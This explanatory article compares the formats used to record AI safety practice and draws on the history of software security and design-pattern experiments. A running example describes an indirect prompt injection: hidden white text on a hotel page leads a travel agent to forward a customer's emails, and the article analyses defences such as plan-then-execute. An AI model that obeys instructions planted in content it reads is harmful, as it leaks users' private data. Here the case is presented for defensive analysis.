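# Writing down AI safety practice: design patterns, standards, checklists and other formats

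## What forms does written safety knowledge take?

People who build and test AI systems learn which designs fail, which tests give misleading results and which precautions are worth taking. They record this knowledge in design patterns, engineering standards, checklists, risk taxonomies, model cards, company safety frameworks and safety cases. AI developers borrowed several of these formats, mostly since about 2018, from architects, programmers, surgeons, pilots and the operators of oil platforms. Codification is the general name for writing down what practitioners know so that people who did not learn it first-hand can use it.

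### The formats

A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem, recorded with its context and drawbacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes one called plan-then-execute for AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out actions. The agent must fix its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. This is meant to limit prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system follows instructions planted in text it reads.

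A pattern language is a set of design patterns with links showing how they combine. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) presents one with twelve patterns for AI agents. One of these, "Prompt Guard", is a filter that scans text for signs of attack before the model receives it. Its entry lists three companion patterns and one drawback, false alarms.

A standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance that a recognised standards body has approved. For example, ISO 26262 covers the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products must perform. The one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, and an auditor can certify a company under it without testing any of its models. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is a type of European standard, the law presumes that the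 product meets the matching part of EU law. EN ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, is a harmonised standard.

A checklist is a short list of items to confirm at a set moment in a task. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has nineteen items, spread over three pauses in an operation. A taxonomy is a system of named categories for risks, weaknesses, attacks or incidents. OWASP, a non-profit community of software-security specialists, maintains a list of ten risks in applications built on language models. The 2026 edition starts with prompt injection and includes misinformation and supply-chain weaknesses, as SC Media reported in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

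A model card is a short structured document that states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2018 and included an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. A system card is a longer report on safety tests and safeguards that AI companies publish with a major model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023.

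A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was an early example. Such policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require specified safeguards once a model reaches them. The 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.

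A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law has required one from operators of offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform.

### What writing leaves out

All of these formats depend on people being able to put what they know into words, which Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued they often cannot do. Skill or judgement that its holder can use but cannot fully state is usually called tacit knowledge. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, or while holding a wrong theory of it. Polanyi thought that a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to something else. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke. Instructions can list some of the particulars,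 but the learner still has to discover how to put them together, so Polanyi considered textbooks of diagnosis useless to a medical student who had not practised at the bedside.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had taken on people from it, and many needed more than one visit.

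In one episode, a source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

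Tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense explains only part of the difficulty. The laboratories competed, and some physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The inventors did not fully understand the device either; one physicist had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Better writing helped. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build from it, but its staff first telephoned to check the tolerances and then changed the electrode material. The study was also small and covered only one device. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a slower case. Western scientists first repeated certain Russian measurements on sapphire in 1999, some twenty years after the originals, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

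Cowan, David and Foray (2000) called their paper, *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, a sceptical economist's guide to the subject. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, explains their argument that much supposedly tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. People wrote some of it down long ago in what the economists call a codebook (the shared terms and rules needed to read a message), which the group now knows so well that nobody consults it. Whether to codify the rest depends on the costs and benefits.

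Codifying knowledge takes more work than it appears to. People have to agree on concepts and vocabulary before they can write the first edition, and every later addition has to fit with what is already there. According to Kimble, codification is most worthwhile when the subject is stable, as with a settled physical process. When the activity is new and its terms keep changing, the work of maintenance offsets some of the benefit. AI safety looks much more like the second case. However, Steinmueller points out in *Economics of knowledge codification* that codification techniques themselves improve, so one generation may be able to write down knowledge that the previous one could only demonstrate.

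Kimble argues against the economists that the written and unwritten parts of a skill work together, so nobody can simply extract one and keep it. The sense of which details matter tends to go missing, as with the electrodes, and so do workarounds. Xerox's early efforts to manage knowledge recorded how the company believed its staff did their jobs and left out what staff had learned in practice, which later proved vital. Codifying too much is also dangerous, as Cowan and his co-authors themselves concede, because an organisation can lock itself into concepts that have gone out of date.

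### From principles to practice

The first wave of codification in AI produced mostly principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped the guidelines that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued over five years. They found that the guidelines converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy) but differed substantially on what these meant and how to put them into effect. Such principles give very little guidance to an engineer who must make a lending model "fair".

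Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave the best-developed account of why. By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles, and their content had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, the patient's health, with legal duties to the patient, where AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders;
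- a long professional history, in which scandals and atrocities forced doctors to revise their norms;
- tried methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and review boards;
- real sanctions, since a doctor can lose the licence to practise, while expulsion from a computing society stops nobody from writing software.

He could also cite a study which found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing society, had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students. A meta-analysis of codes more generally found no discernible effect from a code's mere existence, only from codes that organisations built into their culture and enforced.

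Others reached a similar diagnosis. *From What to How* (2019) judged the gap between principles and practice to be large, and blamed factors including complexity, subjectivity and a lack of standardisation. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that a company's internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before launch. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2023), Lu, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, acknowledged that principles outlast particular technologies, but thought that without further guidance they gave practitioners little beyond truisms. They considered the checklists and documentation templates then emerging to be ad hoc. They searched the literature up to July 2022, drew on 205 academic and 69 industry and government items, and sorted the solutions they found into patterns.

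The online version of CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* uses the word "pattern" loosely, listing "diverse team" and "leadership commitment" alongside actual pieces of software architecture. But unlike a statement of principles, its template requires every entry to give a problem, a solution, consequences and known uses.

Mittelstadt's argument also applies to documents more specific than principles. At best, they supply the missing method, but they don't give developers a common aim, a professional history or a penalty for ignoring them. If codes of ethics change behaviour only where someone enforces them, there is no obvious reason to expect more of an unenforced pattern or checklist.

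### Five properties for comparison

A format's content is only part of what matters about it. The unit a document records may be a problem, a requirement, a category, a test result or an argument, and its author may be anyone from one company to an international committee. Formats also differ in force, meaning what happens to someone who ignores the document, and in checking, meaning how anyone would find out. The time needed for revision can range from an afternoon at a company to years in a committee.

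| Format | Unit recorded | Who writes it | Force | How others check compliance | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design pattern | Problem and solution | Practitioners, researchers | None; designers choose it | Design review, if any | Authors amend entries when they like |
| Standard | Requirement | Expert committees at a standards body | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | Audit or laboratory test | Formal review, usually over years |
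| Checklist | Item to confirm | The profession or team that does the task | The employer's rule | Observation or a signed record | Local users can edit it quickly |
| Taxonomy | Category | Security communities, researchers, agencies | None of its own | Nobody can comply with a category; reviewers can check how people classify | Editors issue new editions |
| Model card or system card | Test result or known limit | The model's developer | Mostly custom; some legal duties | Outsiders repeat the tests, where they have access | A new card with a new model |
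| Frontier safety framework | Commitment tied to a threshold | The company it binds | The company's own promise; some laws require publication | Mostly the company's own reports, with some outside review | The company amends it |
| Safety case | Argument with evidence | The operator or developer | Legal duty in some industries; otherwise voluntary | A regulator or independent reviewer examines the argument | The operator updates it when the system or the evidence changes |

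The same engineering advice can appear in several rows, but the consequences of ignoring it differ greatly. A manufacturer who departs from a harmonised standard loses a legal presumption of compliance and must prove compliance some other way, whereas a designer who ignores the same advice in a pattern catalogue faces no penalty. Frequent editions also do not always mean new content. OWASP issued its list in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the latest edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight of them.

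### One hazard in seven formats

Suppose a travel company runs an AI agent that can browse the web and send email from a customer's account. A customer asks it for hotel prices in Lisbon. One hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the customer's recent messages to an outside address. The agent reads the instruction and forwards the messages. Some researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker put the instruction in data the agent reads instead of giving it to the agent as a user.

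An analyst with a taxonomy gives the event a name and a number so that other teams can count it as the same thing. In OWASP's edition of 3 August 2026, the label would be LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection. That label is debatable. *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide by the software vendor Respan, explains that OWASP applies this list when the model is a component inside an application, and a separate list once the model acts with its own tools and memory. The travel agent has tools, so "goal hijacking" from the separate list might fit better. A high rank also doesn't mean that incidents are frequent. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that practitioners' perception of the risk does not closely match the record of real incidents.

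A design pattern starts from a designer's problem, such as an agent that must read pages anyone can edit while holding tools that can do harm. With plan-then-execute, the agent would commit in advance to reading the hotel pages and then showing the customer a table of prices, so no text on a page could add sending an email to that plan. The entry should also record the drawback Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give, that hostile text can still corrupt the content of the permitted actions.

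A standard's clause is harder to write. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover attacks as specific as white text on a web page. It obliges the company to assess and treat its AI risks, and an auditor could confirm that the company had done so even if its assessment had missed this attack. A technical standard might include a clause such as "the agent shall not send personal data to a recipient named only in untrusted content". A laboratory could test that, but not exhaustively. Filters that look for attacks remain heuristic, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress, so a committee that wanted a guarantee would have to prescribe how engineers build the agent.

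A checklist item might read, "Before launch, confirm that the agent cannot send email after reading outside pages, unless the recipient was in the customer's request." This works well in a launch review, where people stop anyway, but poorly while the agent is running, because it may take hundreds of steps without pausing for a person to confirm anything. Developers can add pauses by requiring the customer to approve each sensitive action, but tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

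A model card gives the share of test pages on which the model followed planted instructions, which helps buyers compare models. But the harm in Lisbon also depended on the email tool, which the travel company added and the model's developer may never have seen. A vulnerable model can be safe inside a well-designed system, and even a fairly resistant one can leak a mailbox if it has too many permissions. A system card can include tests of the model with tools attached, but not with the travel company's tools.

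A frontier safety framework is the poorest fit. These policies deal with catastrophic harm from a model's capabilities, while the forwarded messages are a small harm from the model's failure to resist planted text. A framework could still address the hazard indirectly. For example, the company could promise that no agent with access to the files containing its most capable models would read outside web pages until testers had shown that planted text could not make it copy those files.

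In a safety case, the hazard becomes a claim about one use: "The travel agent will not send a customer's messages to anyone the customer has not named, even when it reads hostile pages." The company would support this claim by arguing that the plan is fixed before the agent reads any page, that ordinary software enforces the plan, and that testers with time and skill failed to get around it. A reviewer could dispute any of these points. Even accepting them all would not give the reviewer grounds to trust the hotel prices, because a hostile page can falsify prices without adding an action to the plan.

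## Which formats changed practice in software security?

Software security has used these formats for longer than AI has. Programmers have had a public catalogue of known flaws since 1999 and a list of the worst web risks since 2003. These documents changed practice in three ways. Some gave vendors, scanners and customers the same name for each flaw. Others became purchasing or legal requirements, so companies that ignored them lost business or broke the rules. Engineers also built some of the advice into the defaults of compilers, libraries and frameworks, so programmers follow it without having read it.

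It is fairly easy to show that firms adopted a standard, but much harder to show that it made their software more secure. Firms that adopt a standard may already be more careful than firms that don't, and nobody can count the attacks a standard prevented.

### Shared names for flaws

Before 1999, every security company named flaws in its own way. One flaw in a sample web program called phf had about a dozen names, so a customer who ran two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, proposed a common list. MITRE launched it in September 1999 as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with 321 entries. An entry is little more than a number, a short description and some references. Contributors added about 40,000 entries in 2024, and the numbers now appear routinely in patches, scanners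 and news reports.

CVE's benefit is coordination, which is hard to measure because there is no comparable industry without it. Giving a flaw a CVE number does not make anyone install the patch. To speed up patching, the US government issued an order in November 2021 that gave its civilian agencies deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were already using, and listed those flaws by CVE number. Officials could hardly have written the order so precisely without CVE numbers.

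A CVE number refers to one flaw in one product. MITRE's companion catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), dates from 2006 and names more than 900 kinds of mistake. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. With CWE, people can count flaws by kind across thousands of products and use the counts to argue about which kinds deserve money and attention.

The OWASP Top 10 for web applications predates OWASP's list for language models. OWASP describes it as an awareness document, but trainers, scanner vendors and customers often treat it as a standard, which is good evidence that it is widely used. Its rankings are poor evidence of its effect. Injection ranked first in 2010, 2013 and 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, but a risk can fall in a ranking because others have grown. OWASP also merged cross-site scripting into injection in 2021, so the ranks from that year on cover a broader category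 than the earlier ones.

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a survey of what firms do to make their software secure. Its founders visited nine companies with established software-security programmes and in 2009 published a list of the activities they saw. By 2021 the survey covered more than 120 firms. Its main influence is probably that a security manager can use it to tell a board that most comparable firms review their designs and their own firm doesn't. But firms choose to take part, so the sample may not be typical. The survey also records activities without measuring flaws in the resulting software, so an activity could be common because it works or because firms copy each other.

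### Do catalogues help people find threats?

Besides naming threats, a catalogue should help people notice ones they would otherwise miss, and a few researchers have tested this. In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) had fifteen professionals from Italian air-traffic companies spend two days assessing a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch the runway through cameras and sensors instead of a window. Each participant worked alone, listing threats to the tower and security controls (safeguards) against them. *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) gives the full design.

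Five participants had no catalogue. The other ten had either a catalogue written for air traffic (32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages) or a general one from Germany's federal information-security office (621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages). Independent industry experts then graded the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| Participants | Number | Mean grade, threats | Mean grade, controls |
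|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security knowledge, no catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| No security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| No security knowledge, no catalogue | 0 | – | – |

Among people who already knew some security, those with a catalogue did much better, and the difference was statistically significant for both threats and controls. But this result is based on nine people, security knowledge was self-reported, and only three of the fifteen had any experience of assessing security risks.

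De Gramatica and colleagues (2015) reported that non-experts with catalogues produced work of the same quality as experts without them. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023), in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, drew a more careful conclusion from the same experiment. They would call two groups equivalent only if the data showed that the gap was smaller than 0.7 of a grade. With six people in one group and five in the other, the data showed neither equivalence nor a real difference, so the result is inconclusive. The experiment also cannot show whether catalogues helped non-experts, because every non-expert had one. The 2015 paper, the thesis and the 2023 paper all report this same experiment with professionals.

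The same team also gave the task to 18 master's students working in pairs. Five pairs used the air-traffic catalogue and four used the general one. Their grades were similar, at 3.33 against 3.08 for threats and 3.27 against 3.58 for controls, but the students with the air-traffic catalogue rated it as clearly more useful than the others rated the general one. This result is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether a document helped them, which are common in this field.

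In focus groups with 20 air-traffic specialists, several senior people wanted to brainstorm first and then use the catalogue to check that they had forgotten nothing. They also valued agreed terms, because teams otherwise could not compare their results. In the experiment, one participant without a catalogue saw neighbours get lost in the 2,500-page one and come back each time with the same two or three items.

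In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) tried a much shorter catalogue, of 19 flaws in a system's design rather than its code. They built it by filtering and grouping entries from CVE, CWE, OWASP and another list. For instance, three CWE entries about identity checks and permissions became one flaw called "missing authentication". Each flaw came with closed questions, such as whether an outside user passes an authentication point before reaching an asset. Three master's and three doctoral students applied the questions to about 30 pages of documents describing a home-monitoring system with 48 known flaws.

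The students took about two and a half hours on average. Of the flaws they reported, 92.6% were real, but they found only 50.4% of the real flaws, even with a list of what to look for and questions to ask at each point. This was partly because the documents often lacked the detail that a question assumed. Tuma and colleagues had no group working without the guidelines, so the study cannot show whether 50% is an improvement. Together, these experiments support using a catalogue to check the work of someone who already knows the subject, but give little support to using it in place of that person.

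### Conditions of purchase

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products. Governments developed them in the 1990s to replace their separate national schemes. A vendor writes a "security target", which states what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against this target, at one of seven levels of rigour. From July 2002 US policy required evaluated products in national-security systems, so vendors who wanted that business paid for evaluations.

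Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth level in October 2002. Ten months later the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 and Windows XP machines around the world. This did not make the certificate false, because the evaluation had assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. But a buyer who saw only the level would not have known about that assumption, which did not hold on the internet. Purchasing rules had produced certificates, but in 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the American scheme for having no measures to show whether evaluation made products more secure.

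The payment-card industry had more power to enforce its rules. The card companies issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004, and merchants and processors must follow it under their contracts. A firm that fails to comply can face fines or higher fees, or lose the right to take cards. The standard also required developers to follow OWASP's guidance on web applications, so a document written to raise awareness became a contractual obligation.

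Even so, compliance was patchy. Verizon, whose staff assess firms against the standard, found that 55.4% of organisations met every requirement between annual assessments in 2016, and only 27.9% in 2019. Firms that passed could also still be breached. Heartland Payment Systems, a US card processor, had passed its assessments when intruders stole data on about 130 million cards in 2008. They used SQL injection, one of the flaws that the standard required developers to prevent. Visa later said that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach, but this is weak evidence that compliance prevents theft, because investigators can nearly always find a lapse afterwards.

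Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, has the best official evaluation of the schemes here. It requires only five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. A firm gets the basic certificate by answering a questionnaire, and an assessor verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the firm's systems. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which a consultancy carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, draws on a survey of 606 current or former certificate holders, interviews with 33 of them, and a comparison survey of 516 organisations that had never been certified.

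The evaluation shows that firms get certified because buyers demand it. The most common main reason for first getting a certificate, given by 35% of users, was that government contracts required it. A third of the contracts users had signed in the previous year also required one. Some firms (15%) now require certificates from their own suppliers. Overall, though, few organisations are certified. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* put the total at 35,000 in June 2023, in a country with about 1.4 million businesses with employees.

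The most prominent evidence that the scheme works comes from insurance. In claims data for 2022, organisations with a certificate made 80% fewer cyber claims than others with the same policy. In a speech on the day the evaluation came out, the UK government gave a figure of 92% and said it could now prove the scheme worked. Both figures come from simply comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones. DSIT's evaluators were more cautious about the difference between the groups. Users rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 among organisations that had never had a certificate. Users also thought it highly likely they would have introduced the controls anyway. If they are right, much of the gap in claims would have existed without the scheme. A better test would follow firms that got a certificate only because a customer insisted.

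The evaluation also repeats a 2015 finding that the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, and that none were mitigated without them. This finding is about what the controls can stop when they are in place, not how many firms have them because of the certificate.

Most users (85%) said the scheme had improved their understanding of cyber risks. But organisations that had never taken part rated their own understanding about as highly, which the evaluators interpreted as overconfidence. Eight percent of users said incidents involving their suppliers had fallen, while 57% said it was too hard to tell.

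A smaller result from the survey is more persuasive. Of the 53 organisations that had a certificate for ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security, but not for Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. A firm can evidently run an approved process for managing risk and still lack basic precautions, and a short list of specific requirements would expose those gaps.

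### Microsoft's own rule

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) relied more on the company's authority over its staff than on customers or regulators. The Code Red and Nimda worms had embarrassed Microsoft in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The Windows division stopped most new work for several weeks while more than 8,000 people took training and searched existing code for flaws. In 2004 Microsoft made the resulting process mandatory for most of its products. Teams had to analyse likely threats during design, run specified tests and pass a final security review before release.

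Microsoft counted 66 vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows Vista, its first desktop version of Windows built entirely under the process, and 119 in the first year of Windows XP. The comparison is flawed because Vista was adopted more slowly at first, researchers' interests had changed, and Microsoft had rewritten much of Windows between the two versions. It is still better evidence than exists for most standards, since the same company built both products and counted their flaws.

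Parts of the programme worked without anyone reading a document. Microsoft banned a list of error-prone C functions and gave programmers a file that made the compiler flag them. Windows XP had shipped with its firewall off by default, and an update in 2004 turned it on. But in 2019 Microsoft reported that memory errors still made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, as they had for more than a decade. Training, reviews and better testing may have reduced the total, but its programmers were still writing in languages that allowed memory errors.

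### Why SQL injection outlived its remedy

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the text of a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the query itself, and may get every customer's record. When Jeff Forristal described the attack publicly in 1998, the remedy, a parameterised query, already existed. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value, not as a command.

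SQL injection was still causing major thefts a quarter of a century later. In 2023 a criminal group used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to take data from more than 2,000 organisations. In March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert asking software makers to eliminate the flaw and recommending parameterised queries. The flaw had survived even though specialists knew about it. By then it had a CWE number and a place in every edition of the OWASP Top 10, and PCI DSS banned it by contract in the payment card industry.

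A better explanation is that the unsafe way stayed available and was often easier. Beginners in PHP, the language behind much of the early web, learned from tutorials that pasted user input into database queries. PHP's original functions for the MySQL database didn't support parameterised queries. A replacement that supported them arrived in 2004, but the old functions remained until 2015. For those eleven years, programmers had to know about the danger to avoid it, and new programmers arrived every year. A query with pasted input also passes ordinary tests, because it works normally until someone attacks it.

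Parameterized queries don't prevent every SQL injection. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table or column name, so a programmer who lets visitors choose how to sort a list may go back to pasting text into the query. Old code also stays in use long after practice improves, and the firm that sells a vulnerable product often bears little of its customers' loss.

Changing the default worked better for a related flaw. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to display text that other visitors' browsers run as code. Programmers can prevent this by converting certain characters before display, and for years guides told them to remember to do so. Two popular web frameworks made the conversion automatic, Django in 2008 and Ruby on Rails in 2010. A programmer using either now has to write extra code to skip the conversion, and a reviewer can search for that code. In a post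 on its work to remove memory errors, Google (2024) cites cross-site scripting as a class of flaw that this approach had already eliminated.

Prompt injection does not yet have an equivalent of the placeholder. A language model takes in the developer's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers in December 2025 not to treat prompt injection and SQL injection as the same problem. Designers can restrict what an agent can do after it reads hostile text, as with the fixed plan for the travel agent, but no library yet makes the text itself harmless.

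### Memory errors in Android

A faulty C or C++ program can write past the end of the space set aside for some data, or keep using memory it has given up. Attackers can often exploit such memory errors to run their own code. Memory-safe languages, including Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the code when it is compiled or by stopping the program before the error happens. Around 2019, the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing new code in these languages and left most of the old code unchanged.

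Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 36% in 2022 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) reported that the 2025 share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. It rose slightly in 2023, then dropped to a projected 36 for 2024, based on a count of 27 by September.

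The numbers fell fast even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that people keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so vulnerabilities have a limited life. If the average lifetime is 2.5 years and the decay is exponential, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5). After five years that is e^(−2), or about 14%, so five-year-old code should have roughly a seventh as many vulnerabilities per line as new code. Lifetimes from a separate study of open-source software imply a smaller gap, a factor of 3.4. By either estimate, most of the danger is in recent code, and a team that changes how it writes new code gets most of the benefit without rewriting the old code.

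Android has no control group, and Google (2022) conceded that correlation was not proof of causation. The company had also introduced a hardened memory allocator and more automated testing during the same years, but it pointed out that other projects using such tools had seen no similar shift. A comparison by language also supports Google's account. Vander Stoep estimates about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's Rust, against about 1,000 per million in its C and C++. That ratio probably overstates Rust's advantage, since the Rust is newer and attackers have had less time to search it, but only a very large bias could account for a factor of several thousand.

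The evidence for Rust is stronger than any available for Cyber Essentials or PCI DSS, partly because Rust's safety rules apply by default. The compiler checks every line each time a programmer builds the software, so nobody has to take a firm's word that it follows the rules. Programmers can opt out, but only in blocks labelled "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in these blocks. In 2025 the Android team found one memory error in unsafe Rust before it reached a public release, and the hardened allocator would have prevented anyone from exploiting it.

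The safer language was also more convenient. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and the team had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Most standards and certificates require a firm to spend money or effort now for a benefit it may never see, but programmers need much less persuading when a change gets their work accepted sooner. Google could also afford years of training and tools to connect Rust with its existing C++, which a small company might not be able to do.

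A default can only prevent what a tool can recognise. A compiler can detect that a program might write outside its memory, but not that a clerk should have no access to payroll records. Between 2019 and 2022, Android's security bulletins listed about 20 vulnerabilities a month. That number stayed fairly steady as memory errors declined, because other kinds of vulnerability replaced them. The replacements were mostly less serious. In 2022, memory errors made up 36% of all the vulnerabilities but 86% of those with the highest severity rating. The total has not fallen since. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of these was a critical flaw that let an attacker run code remotely without any action by the phone's owner.

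Google's case for changing programming languages depended on years of vulnerability records sorted by type, so a shared vocabulary for describing vulnerabilities helped to justify a new default. Law can also require defaults. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to ship them in a secure configuration.

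## Do design patterns help people build safer systems?

With a secure default, most programmers don't need to know about the danger it prevents, but somebody has to design the default. Design patterns are written mainly for that person, who has to adapt the recorded solution to a system the pattern's author never saw.

The evidence that design patterns make systems safer is mixed. In experiments, some patterns helped programmers change a program faster and with fewer mistakes, while others slowed them down. The effects depended heavily on whether the programmers already knew the pattern. One experiment directly tested whether security patterns lead to more secure designs and detected no difference. For AI agents, the best evidence so far is mathematical proof that certain restrictive designs block certain attacks.

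### From balconies to software

The architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues published *A Pattern Language* in 1977. It has 253 patterns, ranging from the distribution of towns to the chairs in a room. One of them, "Six-Foot Balcony", is based on the observation that people hardly ever use a balcony less than six feet deep, because a small group can't sit comfortably around a table there. The solution is to make balconies at least six feet deep and, where possible, set them partly into the building. Each entry lists the larger patterns it belongs to and the smaller ones that complete it. Alexander's group also gave each pattern up to two asterisks to show their confidence in it, a practice that software authors mostly dropped.

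Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham applied the idea to software in 1987, with five patterns for designing windows on a screen. In 1994 Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides, whom programmers call the Gang of Four, published *Design Patterns*, with 23 patterns. They deliberately included only designs that programmers had already used in more than one real system.

Pattern authors use slightly different templates, but most cover the same ground. CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* has seven fields, which would look like this for Decorator, one of the Gang of Four's patterns:

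| Field | Entry for Decorator |
|---|---|
| Context | A program sends data, and users want optional extras such as compression or encryption |
| Problem | If one class handles every combination of extras, it becomes long and easy to break |
| Solution | Put each extra in its own wrapper, which looks to the rest of the program like the thing it wraps |
| Benefits | A programmer can add an extra without touching existing code |
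| Drawbacks | Behaviour is spread over many small pieces, and somebody has to nest the wrappers in the right order |
| Related patterns | Composite, Strategy |
| Known uses | Java's library for reading and writing files |

A pattern differs from ordinary advice mainly in its drawbacks field, where the writer explains when not to use it. The known-uses field is the closest thing to evidence in a pattern. By a common rule of thumb, a pattern needs three known uses, which show that people keep choosing the solution but not that it works better than the alternatives.

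Joseph Yoder and Jeffrey Barcalow brought design patterns to security in 1997 with a set of seven. One of them, "Single Access Point", gives a program only one way in, so that it can check everyone who enters. Many more patterns followed. *Security Patterns* (2018) surveyed 274 papers published between 1997 and 2017 and classed 52% as developing patterns, 35% as using them and only 8% as evaluating them. Most of the evaluations that collected data were favourable. In one, novices with patterns for security testing wrote tests similar to those of experts. But 71% of the evaluations used qualitative methods, such as asking experts for their opinion, and some researchers thought the claims made for patterns went beyond the evidence.

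### What happened when programmers changed the code

The best-known experiment on software patterns took place at a Munich software company in November 1997. Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, in *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions*, gave 29 professional programmers four small programs to modify. Each program came in two versions that did the same job, one built with patterns and one with a simpler design. The programmers modified two programs, took a course on patterns, and then modified the other two. They had about four years of professional experience on average, and roughly half already knew something about patterns.

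The simpler versions lacked some flexibility that the patterns provided and that most of the tasks did not need. This makes it a test of a common temptation, which is to use a pattern because it is there. The main results, in average minutes per task, were:

| Task | Pattern in question | Pattern version | Simpler version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second display to a stock ticker, before the course | Observer | 46.6 | 18.5 | < 0.001 |
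| The same task, after the course | Observer | 20.0 | 16.2 | 0.023 |
| Let displays be added while the ticker runs | Observer | 15.3 | 21.4 | 0.045 |
| Evaluate logical formulas, before the course | Visitor | 47.1 | 52.2 | 0.30 |
| The same task, after the course | Visitor | 42.4 | 29.5 | 0.034 |
| Add error correction to a data channel | Decorator | 28.8 | 46.2 | < 0.001 |
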